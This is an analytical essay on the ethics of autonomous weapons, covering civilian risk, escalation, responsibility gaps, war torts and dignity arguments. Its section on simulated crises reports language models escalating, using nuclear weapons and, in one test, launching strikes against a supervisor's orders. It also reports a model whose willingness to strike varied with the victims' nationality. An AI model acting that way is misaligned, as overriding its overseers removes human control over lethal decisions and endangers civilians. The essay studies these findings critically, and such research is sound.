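The premise that people should reduce wrongful killing leaves open whose deaths count and how much. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war must not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, so it has a duty to use a drone if the drone can do a pilot's job without a significant loss of capability. Riesen extends this duty to psychological and moral harm, such as trauma and guilt, and concludes that states should use autonomous weapons once those weapons comply with the law of war as well as piloted drones do.

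Strawser rejects the extension because he thinks the objections to autonomous weapons override the duty. UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* quotes him as saying, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible." Replacing a drone operator with an autonomous weapon also improves safety less than replacing a pilot with a drone, because an operator in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as anyone can be, though a drone pilot near the front in Ukraine is not. Sparing operators from trauma is a benefit, but it cannot justify killing more civilians.

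Thomas Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, build that limit into their defence of autonomous weapons. Let *r*₁ be the risk of wrongful death that enemy civilians face from the operations of an all-human force, and *r*₂ their risk from a force that includes robots. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- *r*₂ must be lower than *r*₁.
- *r*₂ must be as low as is technologically feasible.

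A lower death toll does not by itself justify using autonomous weapons. If robots saved 100 soldiers but killed 20 more villagers, 80 fewer people would die, yet the army would have moved risk from its soldiers onto people who had not agreed to bear it. If the villagers' risk falls, they have reason to accept the robots even though the soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller compare this with a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might collapse, but the people below are better off if it prevents more drownings than it is expected to cause.

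If an army must make *r*₂ as low as feasible, it seems that it must also keep a person in the loop wherever doing so is feasible and would lower the risk further. Simpson and Müller's defence of autonomous weapons would then become an argument for human approval in those cases.

The comparison with the dam has a weakness. A river floods whether or not anyone builds a dam, but a government can decide not to fight. If cheap robots lead it into a war it would otherwise have avoided, the risk to civilians should be compared with their risk in peacetime, not with their risk in a war fought by people.

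### Fewer errors per strike, more deaths

Simpson and Müller measure risk over whole operations, which matters because a more accurate weapon may be used much more often. If software takes over most of a drone crew's work, an army can carry out many more strikes, including strikes on trucks and individual soldiers that were previously not worth a crew's time. The figures below are invented.

| | Piloted drones | Autonomous drones |
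|---|---|---|
| Strikes per month | 100 | 600 |
| Strikes on a wrong target | 10% | 4% |
| Number of wrong strikes | 10 | 24 |
| Civilian deaths, at two per wrong strike | 20 | 48 |

The error rate falls by more than half, yet more than twice as many civilians die. If *N* is the number of strikes, *e* the error rate and *k* the average number of deaths per error, then

civilian deaths = *N* × *e* × *k*.

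Reducing *e* from 10 to 4 percent saves lives only if the number of strikes stays below two and a half times its previous level. But an army that replaced thousands of unguided shells with 600 drones might kill far fewer people, and more strikes might shorten a war. A government that claims a humanitarian benefit should therefore publish total civilian deaths and the number of strikes, as well as the error rate.

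Shared errors, already a danger within a swarm, can also affect a whole fleet. A bad software update could make every drone in an army start mistaking dusty ambulances for military trucks at once. Engineers can send out a correction just as quickly, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and that takes longer if no one watches the strikes.

### Easier wars and faster ones

In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Denise Garcia (2026) warns that military AI could lower the threshold for war and speed up fighting until people can no longer control it. She identifies plausible risks but does not measure them.

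Critics worry that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for war, because leaders who expect few of their own soldiers to die will face less opposition at home. Riesen replies that the same objection applies to piloted drones and to anything else that makes fighting safer, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are different. That is a fair demand, but autonomous weapons could lower the threshold even if drones do too. The United States carried out several hundred drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and it seems very unlikely that it would have sent soldiers on as many raids there. Autonomy would remove a further restraint, the need for trained crews. No one knows how many more wars this would cause.

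Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. Suppose two navies each program their patrol drones to answer any attack with two attacks, a rule that either might defend as a deterrent. One accidental shot brings two in reply, then four, then eight. If each reply takes five seconds, the tenth comes after 50 seconds and consists of 1,024 attacks, before either commander has had time to telephone the other. The navies could prevent this by capping replies or by having the drones withdraw after the first exchange unless a person orders otherwise, but each would have to accept that its opponent might not have such a rule.

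### Language models in simulated crises

Advice from language models could also lead to escalation. Hiebert cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battlefield situations. Researchers have therefore tested how language models behave as advisers and leaders in simulated crises. These tests don't cover the small recognition programs that steer drones.

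In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight countries in simulations that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five tended to escalate suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Nuclear attacks were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a later test of twelve models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

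*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally an "accident" replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told it was an accident.

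| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with each model playing 14 games, so 7 percent would be a single game. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents that pushed an already extreme move to the top of the escalation ladder. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit, but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games.

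The design of Payne's games may have encouraged this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis in which models set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. The two sides avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. They ran each version only a few times and cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

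A much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If each turn carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be about 28 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The figure for GPT-5.2 was 64 percent, so the rest of the gap probably reflects the deadlines, the pressure to win and opponents that kept escalating. The number of players may matter too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026),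 where models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for armies is that the models' answers were unstable. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues also report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

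None of this shows that the models are more warlike than human leaders. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but they tested older systems, and developers have since replaced many of the models in the 2026 tests as well. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games can expose a model's failures but cannot prove it safe enough to advise on real decisions. The results are reason enough not to act on a single answer, or to assume that a model that was restrained in one test will stay restrained when it has a deadline and a goal.

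### Armed groups

Hiebert also mentions the fear that extremists will acquire autonomous weapons. Armed groups already use drones, as Islamic State did when it dropped grenades from small quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Autonomy would let such groups attack despite jamming and with fewer trained pilots. The computer in the Molniya drone that hit Zaporizhzhia is widely sold.

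Poor accuracy is less of an obstacle to these groups than to a law-abiding army. A group that wants to kill whoever is in a market only needs a weapon that can detect people, even if it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. States that develop autonomous weapons to spare civilians should therefore weigh the harm others could do with copies, and protect the software and designs as carefully as the explosives.

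## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search farmland for two hours for the rocket launchers that are shelling a town. Intelligence staff report that the residents have left, and a lawyer approves the launch. The commander knows from tests that the classifier mistakes about one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. In the second hour, a bus with irrigation pipes strapped to its roof enters the area because a bridge on its usual road has collapsed. The training images contained nothing like it. The classifier gives "launcher" a score of 0.94, the munition dives, and ten passengers die. The munition has no radio link, so nobody could have called it off.

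An autonomous weapon can kill someone wrongly even though nobody wanted the death or obviously broke a rule. Some philosophers conclude that no one can fairly be held responsible for such deaths, and that this alone makes the weapons wrong to use.

### How learning machines loosen control

The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about civilian machines. In it, Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. The maker of an ordinary device passes control to the user through the operating manual, which states what the device will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user expects candles to do that.

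A manual cannot do this for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Neural networks are also opaque to their engineers, who have to let a network make errors if it keeps learning in use, because it learns by trial and error.

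The munition is a milder case than the lift because its weights are fixed, but its classifier is just as opaque. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws rather than ban them.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion for weapons. His argument has four premises:

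1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmer cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does.
3. The commander who sends it cannot either.
4. Nor can the machine.

It follows that armies must not use these weapons. Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war, but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with landmines.

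If the programmer warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, whoever uses it takes on that risk. The more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers are responsible for what it does, much as parents are less responsible for their children once they grow up. Sparrow thinks a commander whose weapon really chooses its own targets can't be held responsible the way a gunner is for shells that land off target, because the commander's orders influence the weapon's actions without determining them. Holding the machine itself responsible would mean being able to punish it, and the munition that hit the bus was destroyed when it exploded. Punishment also requires suffering, and a machine that could truly suffer would have the moral standing of a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a being with that standing in danger.

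Sparrow's example is a machine that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. The munition has no such reasons. Sparrow says that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. By that standard, the commander is responsible for the strike on the bus, as a gunner is for a stray shell. But the strike still raises Matthias's problem, because nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. An agent built on a language model comes closer to Sparrow's example than the munition does, because it works out its own plan.

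### What each person could have done

| Person | Knew | Could foresee | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The error rate on test images | That some unfamiliar vehicle would fool the classifier, but not which | Tested more kinds of vehicle, including loaded ones |
| Official who approved the weapon | The error rate and the planned number of launches | That some civilian vehicle would almost certainly be hit | Set a stricter standard or tighter limits |
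| Intelligence officer | That residents had left | That traffic might change | Checked the roads again before launch |
| Commander | The error rate and the report on residents | A small risk to any stray vehicle | Shortened the search or cancelled it |

If the commander expects five stray vehicles during the search, the chance of a wrongful attack is about 0.5 percent. If the army makes 1,000 such searches, it should expect about five wrongful attacks, and the chance of none is below 1 percent. The official therefore knows much more than the commander about what the weapon will do, although the commander is closer to the deaths. The estimates of 0.5 percent and five attacks are probably too low, because the tests left out vehicles like the bus.

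### Answering for a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise about the commander. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur in those situations without the order. The commander does not control whether the munition hits this bus, but does control whether people in the area face the risk of a mistaken attack. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that picks one of two captives at random to kill. The killer is plainly responsible even though he does not control which captive dies.

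Good intentions do not remove this responsibility. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The head has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was a good one. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and someone can be answerable without being blameworthy.

A defender of Sparrow can reply that the passengers' families are owed more than an explanation of why a 0.5 percent risk seemed acceptable. Himmelreich's account of what the commander controls is also too loose, because "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed" is true of every launch. The commander is answerable because they impose a risk whose size they know, at least roughly. If the tests are too poor to show its size, launching the weapon is already a fault.

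A paper from HCSS (2025), a strategic studies centre in The Hague, argues that a self-learning weapon's unpredictability does not morally excuse politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable and might kill many people. This holds even if they cannot be held legally responsible. The argument works well against the official in the table, who could have predicted a case like the bus, though not its details.

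### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller reject the first premise. They describe a bridge that was built to the proper standard but collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. A system's tolerance level, in their terms, is how reliable it ought to be. For a weapon, officials must set that level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must respect the limits on use. If they all do so, some civilians may still die without anyone being blameworthy.

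One wrongful attack on a bus is not enough to establish whether anyone failed to make the munition as safe as it should be. Simpson and Müller compare this to the malaria drug mefloquine, where one patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is less safe than it should be, because that depends on how many other patients have them. If the munition may wrongly attack no more than one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines, a rate of one in 1,500 across all its flights meets the standard, while a rate of one in 200 means somebody has failed. An army that doesn't record these rates cannot justify calling the attack on the bus an accident.

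Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which no one is to blame, as when a hidden flaw sends a shell into a house. Sparrow can grant this and insist that such deaths would be typical of autonomous weapons. Whether they would be depends on how carefully armies test the weapons and record who knew what. A better defense of Sparrow is that the bus case differs from the bridge case. People who use a bridge benefit from it and can influence its safety standard through their government, but the bus passengers had no say in a standard set by an enemy army. Simpson and Müller require the weapon to lower civilians' risk, which gives the passengers a reason to accept it but still gives them no say in the standard.

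### Whether a weapon can be half an agent

Michael Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that Sparrow's premises are inconsistent. In his view, a weapon either is an agent that can guide itself by moral reasons or is not. If it is, it can be responsible for what it does, but it may also have rights, and switching it off could wrong it. If it is not, people are responsible for any harm they knew or should have known about and could have avoided, and any other harm is a genuine accident. He compares the weapon to an institution whose procedures are carried out by software instead of office workers.

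Sparrow answers that there is a middle case, and gives child soldiers as an example. They make choices but are not fully responsible for them, and their commanders do not fully control them. Simpson and Müller use the same example against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and they have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They do accept that there was a responsibility gap when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. That case differs from an autonomous weapon's because somebody always arms and launches a weapon, and nobody had armed the boys and sent them out.

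That defeats the comparison when the weapon is known to be incompetent. The army in the bus case had reason to think its munition was competent, so the launch alone does not prove negligence. If nobody was negligent, Robillard would call the killing an accident. A reader of his post objected that even if there is no responsibility gap in principle, so many people may each have contributed so little that nobody can work out whom to blame.

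The premise about the machine has critics as well. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots. Even if punishment made sense for some future machine, it would do little for the passengers' families.

### Sharing blame and accepting it in advance

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) adds that wrongful strikes are likely to come from a series of linked errors by people and machines, so accountability should cover the whole system. An outdated road report, tests without loaded vehicles and a long search all contributed to the bus strike, and correcting any one of them might have saved the passengers.

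An organisation can be at fault even when none of its members is, so Sparrow's defender cannot rule out blame by showing that each person acted reasonably. The ministry may have given nobody the job of telling the engineers what local vehicles look like. It would then be to blame for how it divided the work, but Sparrow's list of candidates for responsibility leaves organisations out.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior figure, such as a president or general, sign a "blank check" before the weapons are used, accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They agree with Sparrow that blaming a commander without consent would be unfair, but think that free and informed consent makes it fair, much as a ship's captain accepts responsibility for the crew by taking the post. They add that the army should not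 use the weapons if nobody will sign.

The proposal to have someone accept responsibility in advance would give the signatory a strong reason to demand better tests. But consent does not make someone guilty. A court would not let a volunteer serve a murderer's sentence, and a general who did everything properly does not commit a crime by signing a form. Signing can fairly require the general to explain the attack, resign or arrange compensation, but it does not justify prison.

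### What the law requires

"Responsible" covers several different things in law and morality:

| Kind | Who bears it | What it requires | The bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | People, perhaps organisations | A bad choice they could have avoided | Depends on whether anyone ignored a risk |
| Criminal guilt | Individuals | A war crime, with intent or sometimes recklessness | Nobody, on these facts |
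| Command responsibility | Superiors | A subordinate's crime that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish | Nobody, because no subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by its agents | Disputed |
| Compensation | Usually the state | Depends on the scheme, and may not require fault | Possible |

A state can be held responsible for any breach of the law of war by its agents, while criminal law covers only certain serious violations by individuals (SIPRI 2022).

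Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that a prosecutor has to show not only that the accused caused the deaths but also that they acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that this mental element is especially hard to show when the machine's behaviour was unpredictable. If an engineer had warned the commander that the classifier misidentified loaded buses, and the commander launched the weapon beside a bus route anyway, that could be reckless. If the warning was in a report that the commander never opened, the launch was probably negligent, and war crimes law generally leaves negligence to military discipline. The statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower, since its crime of attacking civilians requires *intentionally* directing the attack at them.

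In *War Torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016) argues that an autonomous weapon may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that no one should be criminally liable in such a case. She is right, because a war crimes conviction marks a person as having done something gravely wrong. But requiring intent or recklessness also gives officials a reason to test less, since those who order fewer tests will know of fewer dangers and be harder to convict. Armies therefore need a separate duty to test these weapons, with penalties for neglecting it even if nobody dies.

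*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts extend command responsibility to cover recommendation software such as Lavender by treating programs as "digital subordinates". It favors this approach over strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. But command responsibility depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and a program cannot have the intent that a crime requires. If courts dropped the requirement of a subordinate's crime, a commander could be convicted of a war crime for negligence alone.

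The useful part of the doctrine is that commanders must act on what they learn. After the strike on the first bus, the commander knows that loaded vehicles can fool the classifier. Launching the same munition near another road without changing anything would be much closer to recklessness. This duty only works if somebody investigates the first strike and passes on the result.

### War torts

*Rethinking SLIC* points out that state responsibility generally does not depend on anyone's guilty mind. *Alternatives Humanitaires* (2026) reports that the UN talks have reaffirmed that states remain responsible for the AI they use in war. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique problem for the law of state responsibility.

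A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay. Modern tort law developed alongside the dangerous machines of the Industrial Revolution, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons call for "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state is responsible. War torts would complement criminal law. Victims' families would not need to find a guilty person, and the state would pay for the risks it chose to take.

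The more a state must pay for each wrongful death, the more financial reason it has to prevent such deaths. If each launch has a 0.5 percent risk of a wrongful attack that kills ten people, and the state owes $500,000 per death, the expected cost per launch is 0.005 × 10 × $500,000 = $25,000. That is a good reason to pay for better tests. In Iraq, American commanders could generally offer up to $2,500 for a death. At that rate, the expected cost per launch is $125, and the state has almost no financial reason to change anything.

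The bus case also shows a problem with limiting war torts to violations. The munition hit civilians, but the army took precautions and made an honest mistake, so its government would probably deny that it broke the law. A scheme certain to cover the passengers would have to require payment whenever an autonomous weapon kills civilians who were not its target, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Governments might resist this less if paying did not count as admitting guilt. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability.

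That payment came eight years after the *Vincennes* fired, and only after Iran brought a case at the International Court of Justice. Families cannot bring such a case, because only states can be parties before that court. The same court ruled in 2012 that states are immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over what their armed forces do there during an armed conflict. War torts would therefore need a claims commission or a fund that families could apply to directly. Families who were paid still would not know why the bus was hit, so the scheme should also require the state to investigate and publish its findings.

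### The supervisor who takes the blame

Suppose the army responds to the bus strike by adding a radio link and an operator with an abort button. She watches twelve munitions at once. When one of them finds another loaded bus, her screen shows a small grey image and the word "launcher" for eight seconds, while a different munition needs her attention. She does not press the button, and the army's report blames her for the deaths.

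The report would be unfair to the operator even though she was formally on the loop. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician if the vehicle falls into a hole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant control may also be hard to enforce in court. If nobody had told the operator what the classifier gets wrong, only someone else could meet their tracing condition, such as an engineer or official who knew this and accepted responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Detroit's investigators were in a similar position when their police chief blamed them for a false match by software he knew to be unreliable.

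Senior officers can also avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this the most pressing ethical risk and fears that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. In the same investigation, a general can blame the operator while the operator blames the score on her screen.

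In a substitution test, accident investigators ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The army could show ten other operators the recorded feeds from twelve munitions each, without telling them what is coming. If nine of them also miss the bus, the fault lies with whoever assigned twelve munitions to one person, but if all ten see it, blaming the original operator may be fair. The army should run the same test before it fields the system, and have the officer who decides how many munitions each operator watches sign for the result.

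## Whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill

Suppose an army has a weapon that is better than any soldier at telling fighters from civilians. In 1,000 attacks it would wrongly kill 5 people, where soldiers would wrongly kill 50. The army has tested the weapon, answers for its mistakes and compensates the victims' families. The weapon searches a hillside for enemy troops, finds a sentry and kills him. The law of war allows the army to kill the sentry, and a sniper might have done the same. Some critics think the army has still done something wrong, because no human decided that this particular man should die.

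In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates the question of whether autonomous weapons can target people properly from the question of whether armies should use them even if they can. Better software might settle the first question, but Heyns, who had called for moratoria as a UN special rapporteur in 2013, thinks it cannot settle the second.

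### The argument from dignity

Human Rights Watch, the philosopher Peter Asaro and some governments have also appealed to dignity, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) recounts. The versions that Heyns and Asaro defend come down to roughly this:

1. A person whom an army may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity, which includes not being treated as a mere object.
2. An army respects that right only if a human being considers whether to use deadly force in the case at hand.
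3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being has considered this.
4. Armies therefore must not use autonomous weapons against people.

Heyns supports the second premise with two comparisons. Human rights bodies object to a mandatory death penalty because a legislature then decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge can consider the individual. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the passengers' right to dignity. Heyns thinks whoever programs or activates a fully autonomous weapon likewise decides who will die in advance and in the abstract.

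He also argues that the weapon removes the chance of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. The sentry cannot choose to spare a target. Accuracy figures leave out this loss, because killing a lawful target never counts as a mistake. A weapon that made 5 errors where soldiers made 50 could still kill more people in total, because soldiers sometimes let an enemy go.

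### How much ordinary warfare the argument would forbid

Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) notes that there is little consensus on what dignity is. Koch, in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, explains that the argument from dignity appeals to opponents of these weapons because, unlike an argument from error rates, it still applies when the technology improves. But no one can observe dignity, so it is difficult to show that a weapon violates it. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and asks for independent evidence.

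Heyns tries to supply some with his comparisons, but they fit the sentry badly. A judge has to look at the individual because punishment depends on what that individual did. The passengers on the airliner were innocent. The sentry is a target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, whatever he is like, and Heyns accepts that commanders may attack whole categories of people on that basis. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each person in it individually, so if the second premise requires this, it rules out most ordinary warfare.

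Heyns answers that someone must deliberate at some point in the process leading to an attack, though not before every shot. This standard permits the artillery crew's attack, but it may also permit an attack by an autonomous weapon. An officer who studied the ammunition dump and sent the weapon to kill its guards has deliberated about as much as the officer who ordered the shelling. Heyns would accept a weapon that enters a building and kills a commander whom people have identified, if it strikes soon after launch. His argument therefore counts mainly against weapons that search a wide area for anyone who fits a description, which most accounts of meaningful human control already rule out.

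Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. She supports a ban, but finds that other weapons and technologies also violate dignity, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She reviews Ozlem Ulgen's argument that autonomous weapons treat people unequally by taking one side out of physical danger while putting the other in more; piloted drones also do this.

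### What the victims might prefer

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, one of the critics Sharkey lists, doubts that it matters to the victims whether a human or a machine selected them. Civilians near the fighting may even prefer the machine. Simpson and Müller argued that villagers have reason to accept robots that lower their risk, in this case by cutting wrongful deaths from 50 to 5.

Heyns replies that knowing one might die this way affects the dignity of the living, and that human rights do not always favour whatever saves the most lives. Torture, for example, stays forbidden even if it would reveal the location of a bomb. But torture sacrifices one person to benefit others, whereas the villagers would both bear the indignity and receive the benefit. It would be odd to protect their dignity against their wishes if 45 more people would die as a result. The sentry, however, does not benefit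 from the weapon's accuracy, and he might well prefer a sniper who could decide to let him live. The appeal to preferences therefore answers Heyns well for civilians but poorly for enemy soldiers.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, thought that the common aversion to autonomous weapons was sound but that philosophers had defended it badly. One of their two arguments concerns motives:

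1. Those who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
2. A machine does not act for reasons, because it has no attitudes about what counts for or against an action.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills, the machine has made the decision.
4. There is therefore something morally wrong with the killing, even if the target is lawful.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but is entirely unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight. Armies do end up with a few sociopaths because screening is imperfect, but Purves and colleagues think it would be much worse to recruit them in large numbers as a matter of policy. Fielding autonomous weapons would be a policy of that kind.

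They conclude that there is always a reason against using the weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. This is weaker than calling for a ban, because an army with the weapon that makes 5 errors instead of 50 could accept their whole argument and still use it.

The third premise is doubtful. A cruise missile has no reasons for killing either, but people don't object to it on that ground, because those who aimed it had reasons. The autonomous weapon compares a score with a threshold, which is not a decision in the sense that a soldier's is. If officers had good reasons to attack the guards at the dump, they acted on those reasons by sending the weapon. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri rejects the idea that a targeting decision is always flawed simply because a machine made it.

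A defender can say that the officers' reasons were general, and that killing this sentry required a reason that applied to him. But a sniper may also have only the general reason. A bad motive also may not make a permissible killing wrong. A sniper who shoots the sentry out of hatred for foreigners is a worse person than one who shoots to protect a town, but both were equally permitted to attack him.

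### Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

The other argument of Purves and colleagues is about programming. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the steps, which are roughly these:

1. A machine that is to comply with the ethics of war must replicate human moral judgement.
2. Engineers program machines with step-by-step instructions, so they could do this only if moral judgement reduced to a complete list of principles.
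3. It does not.
4. Machines therefore cannot comply with the ethics of war.

The law on civilians who join in the fighting illustrates the third step. Under the Red Cross's guidelines, as Sharkey describes them, these civilians become lawful targets only if their actions adversely affect military operations, cause the harm directly, and are meant to support one side against the other. A driver who takes shells to a gun in action may meet all three tests, while one who takes bread to the same crew does not. Someone has to interpret "directly" in every case in between. Sharkey adds that a person could recognise children as victims when an armed group has forced them to carry rifles.

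The second step no longer holds, because engineers could use machine learning to train a model on thousands of officers' judgements without stating any principle, much as they train image classifiers. The model might judge badly, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when its willingness to strike varied with the victims' nationality, but one model's poor performance does not prove that no machine could do better. The remaining difficulty is that testers need correct answers to mark a model against, but experienced officers disagree about proportionality.

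Burri's more direct reply, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, is that a weapon does not have to be a sophisticated moral thinker to inflict almost only permissible harm. People can do the moral thinking beforehand, for example by setting a limit on civilian harm, and use the weapon only where little judgement is still needed. On the hillside, this would work only as long as nobody there was surrendering, wounded or a twelve-year-old child.

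*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) tries to prove mathematically that machine ethics has a limit. It constructs a dilemma, modelled on the trolley problem, in which finding the better option requires determining whether a given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it for every program. The paper's proof is valid, but nobody knows of a human who can solve the problem for every program either, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a soldier to a machine.

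### Four comparison cases

An objection specific to autonomous weapons should not apply to weapons that seem acceptable, or fail to apply to ones that seem worse. Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the premises.

| Case | Dignity | Right reasons | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile aimed at a barracks | No objection; planners considered the attack | No objection; the planners had reasons | No objection; the planners judged |
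| Landmine | Objection | No objection; the mine does not choose | Objection; nobody judges who steps on it |
| Indifferent conscript who shoots whoever he is told to | Doubtful; a human decides, but barely considers the victim | Objection | No objection in principle; he could use his judgement |
| Machine that attacks only unoccupied machines | No objection | Little or none | Objection only if people may be nearby |
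| Accurate weapon hunting soldiers on a hillside | Objection, unless someone considered this attack | Objection that accuracy may outweigh | Depends on who else is there |

Landmines are the hardest case for the right-reasons argument. Suppose engineers improved a mine so that it recognised children and did not explode under them. Purves and colleagues accept that the improved mine would face an objection that does not apply to the old one, because only the new one chooses whom to kill. They add that its better discrimination counts in its favour and may outweigh the objection. But it is strange that making a mine spare children should introduce any new moral fault, and this suggests that the argument is wrong about what makes autonomous weapons objectionable.

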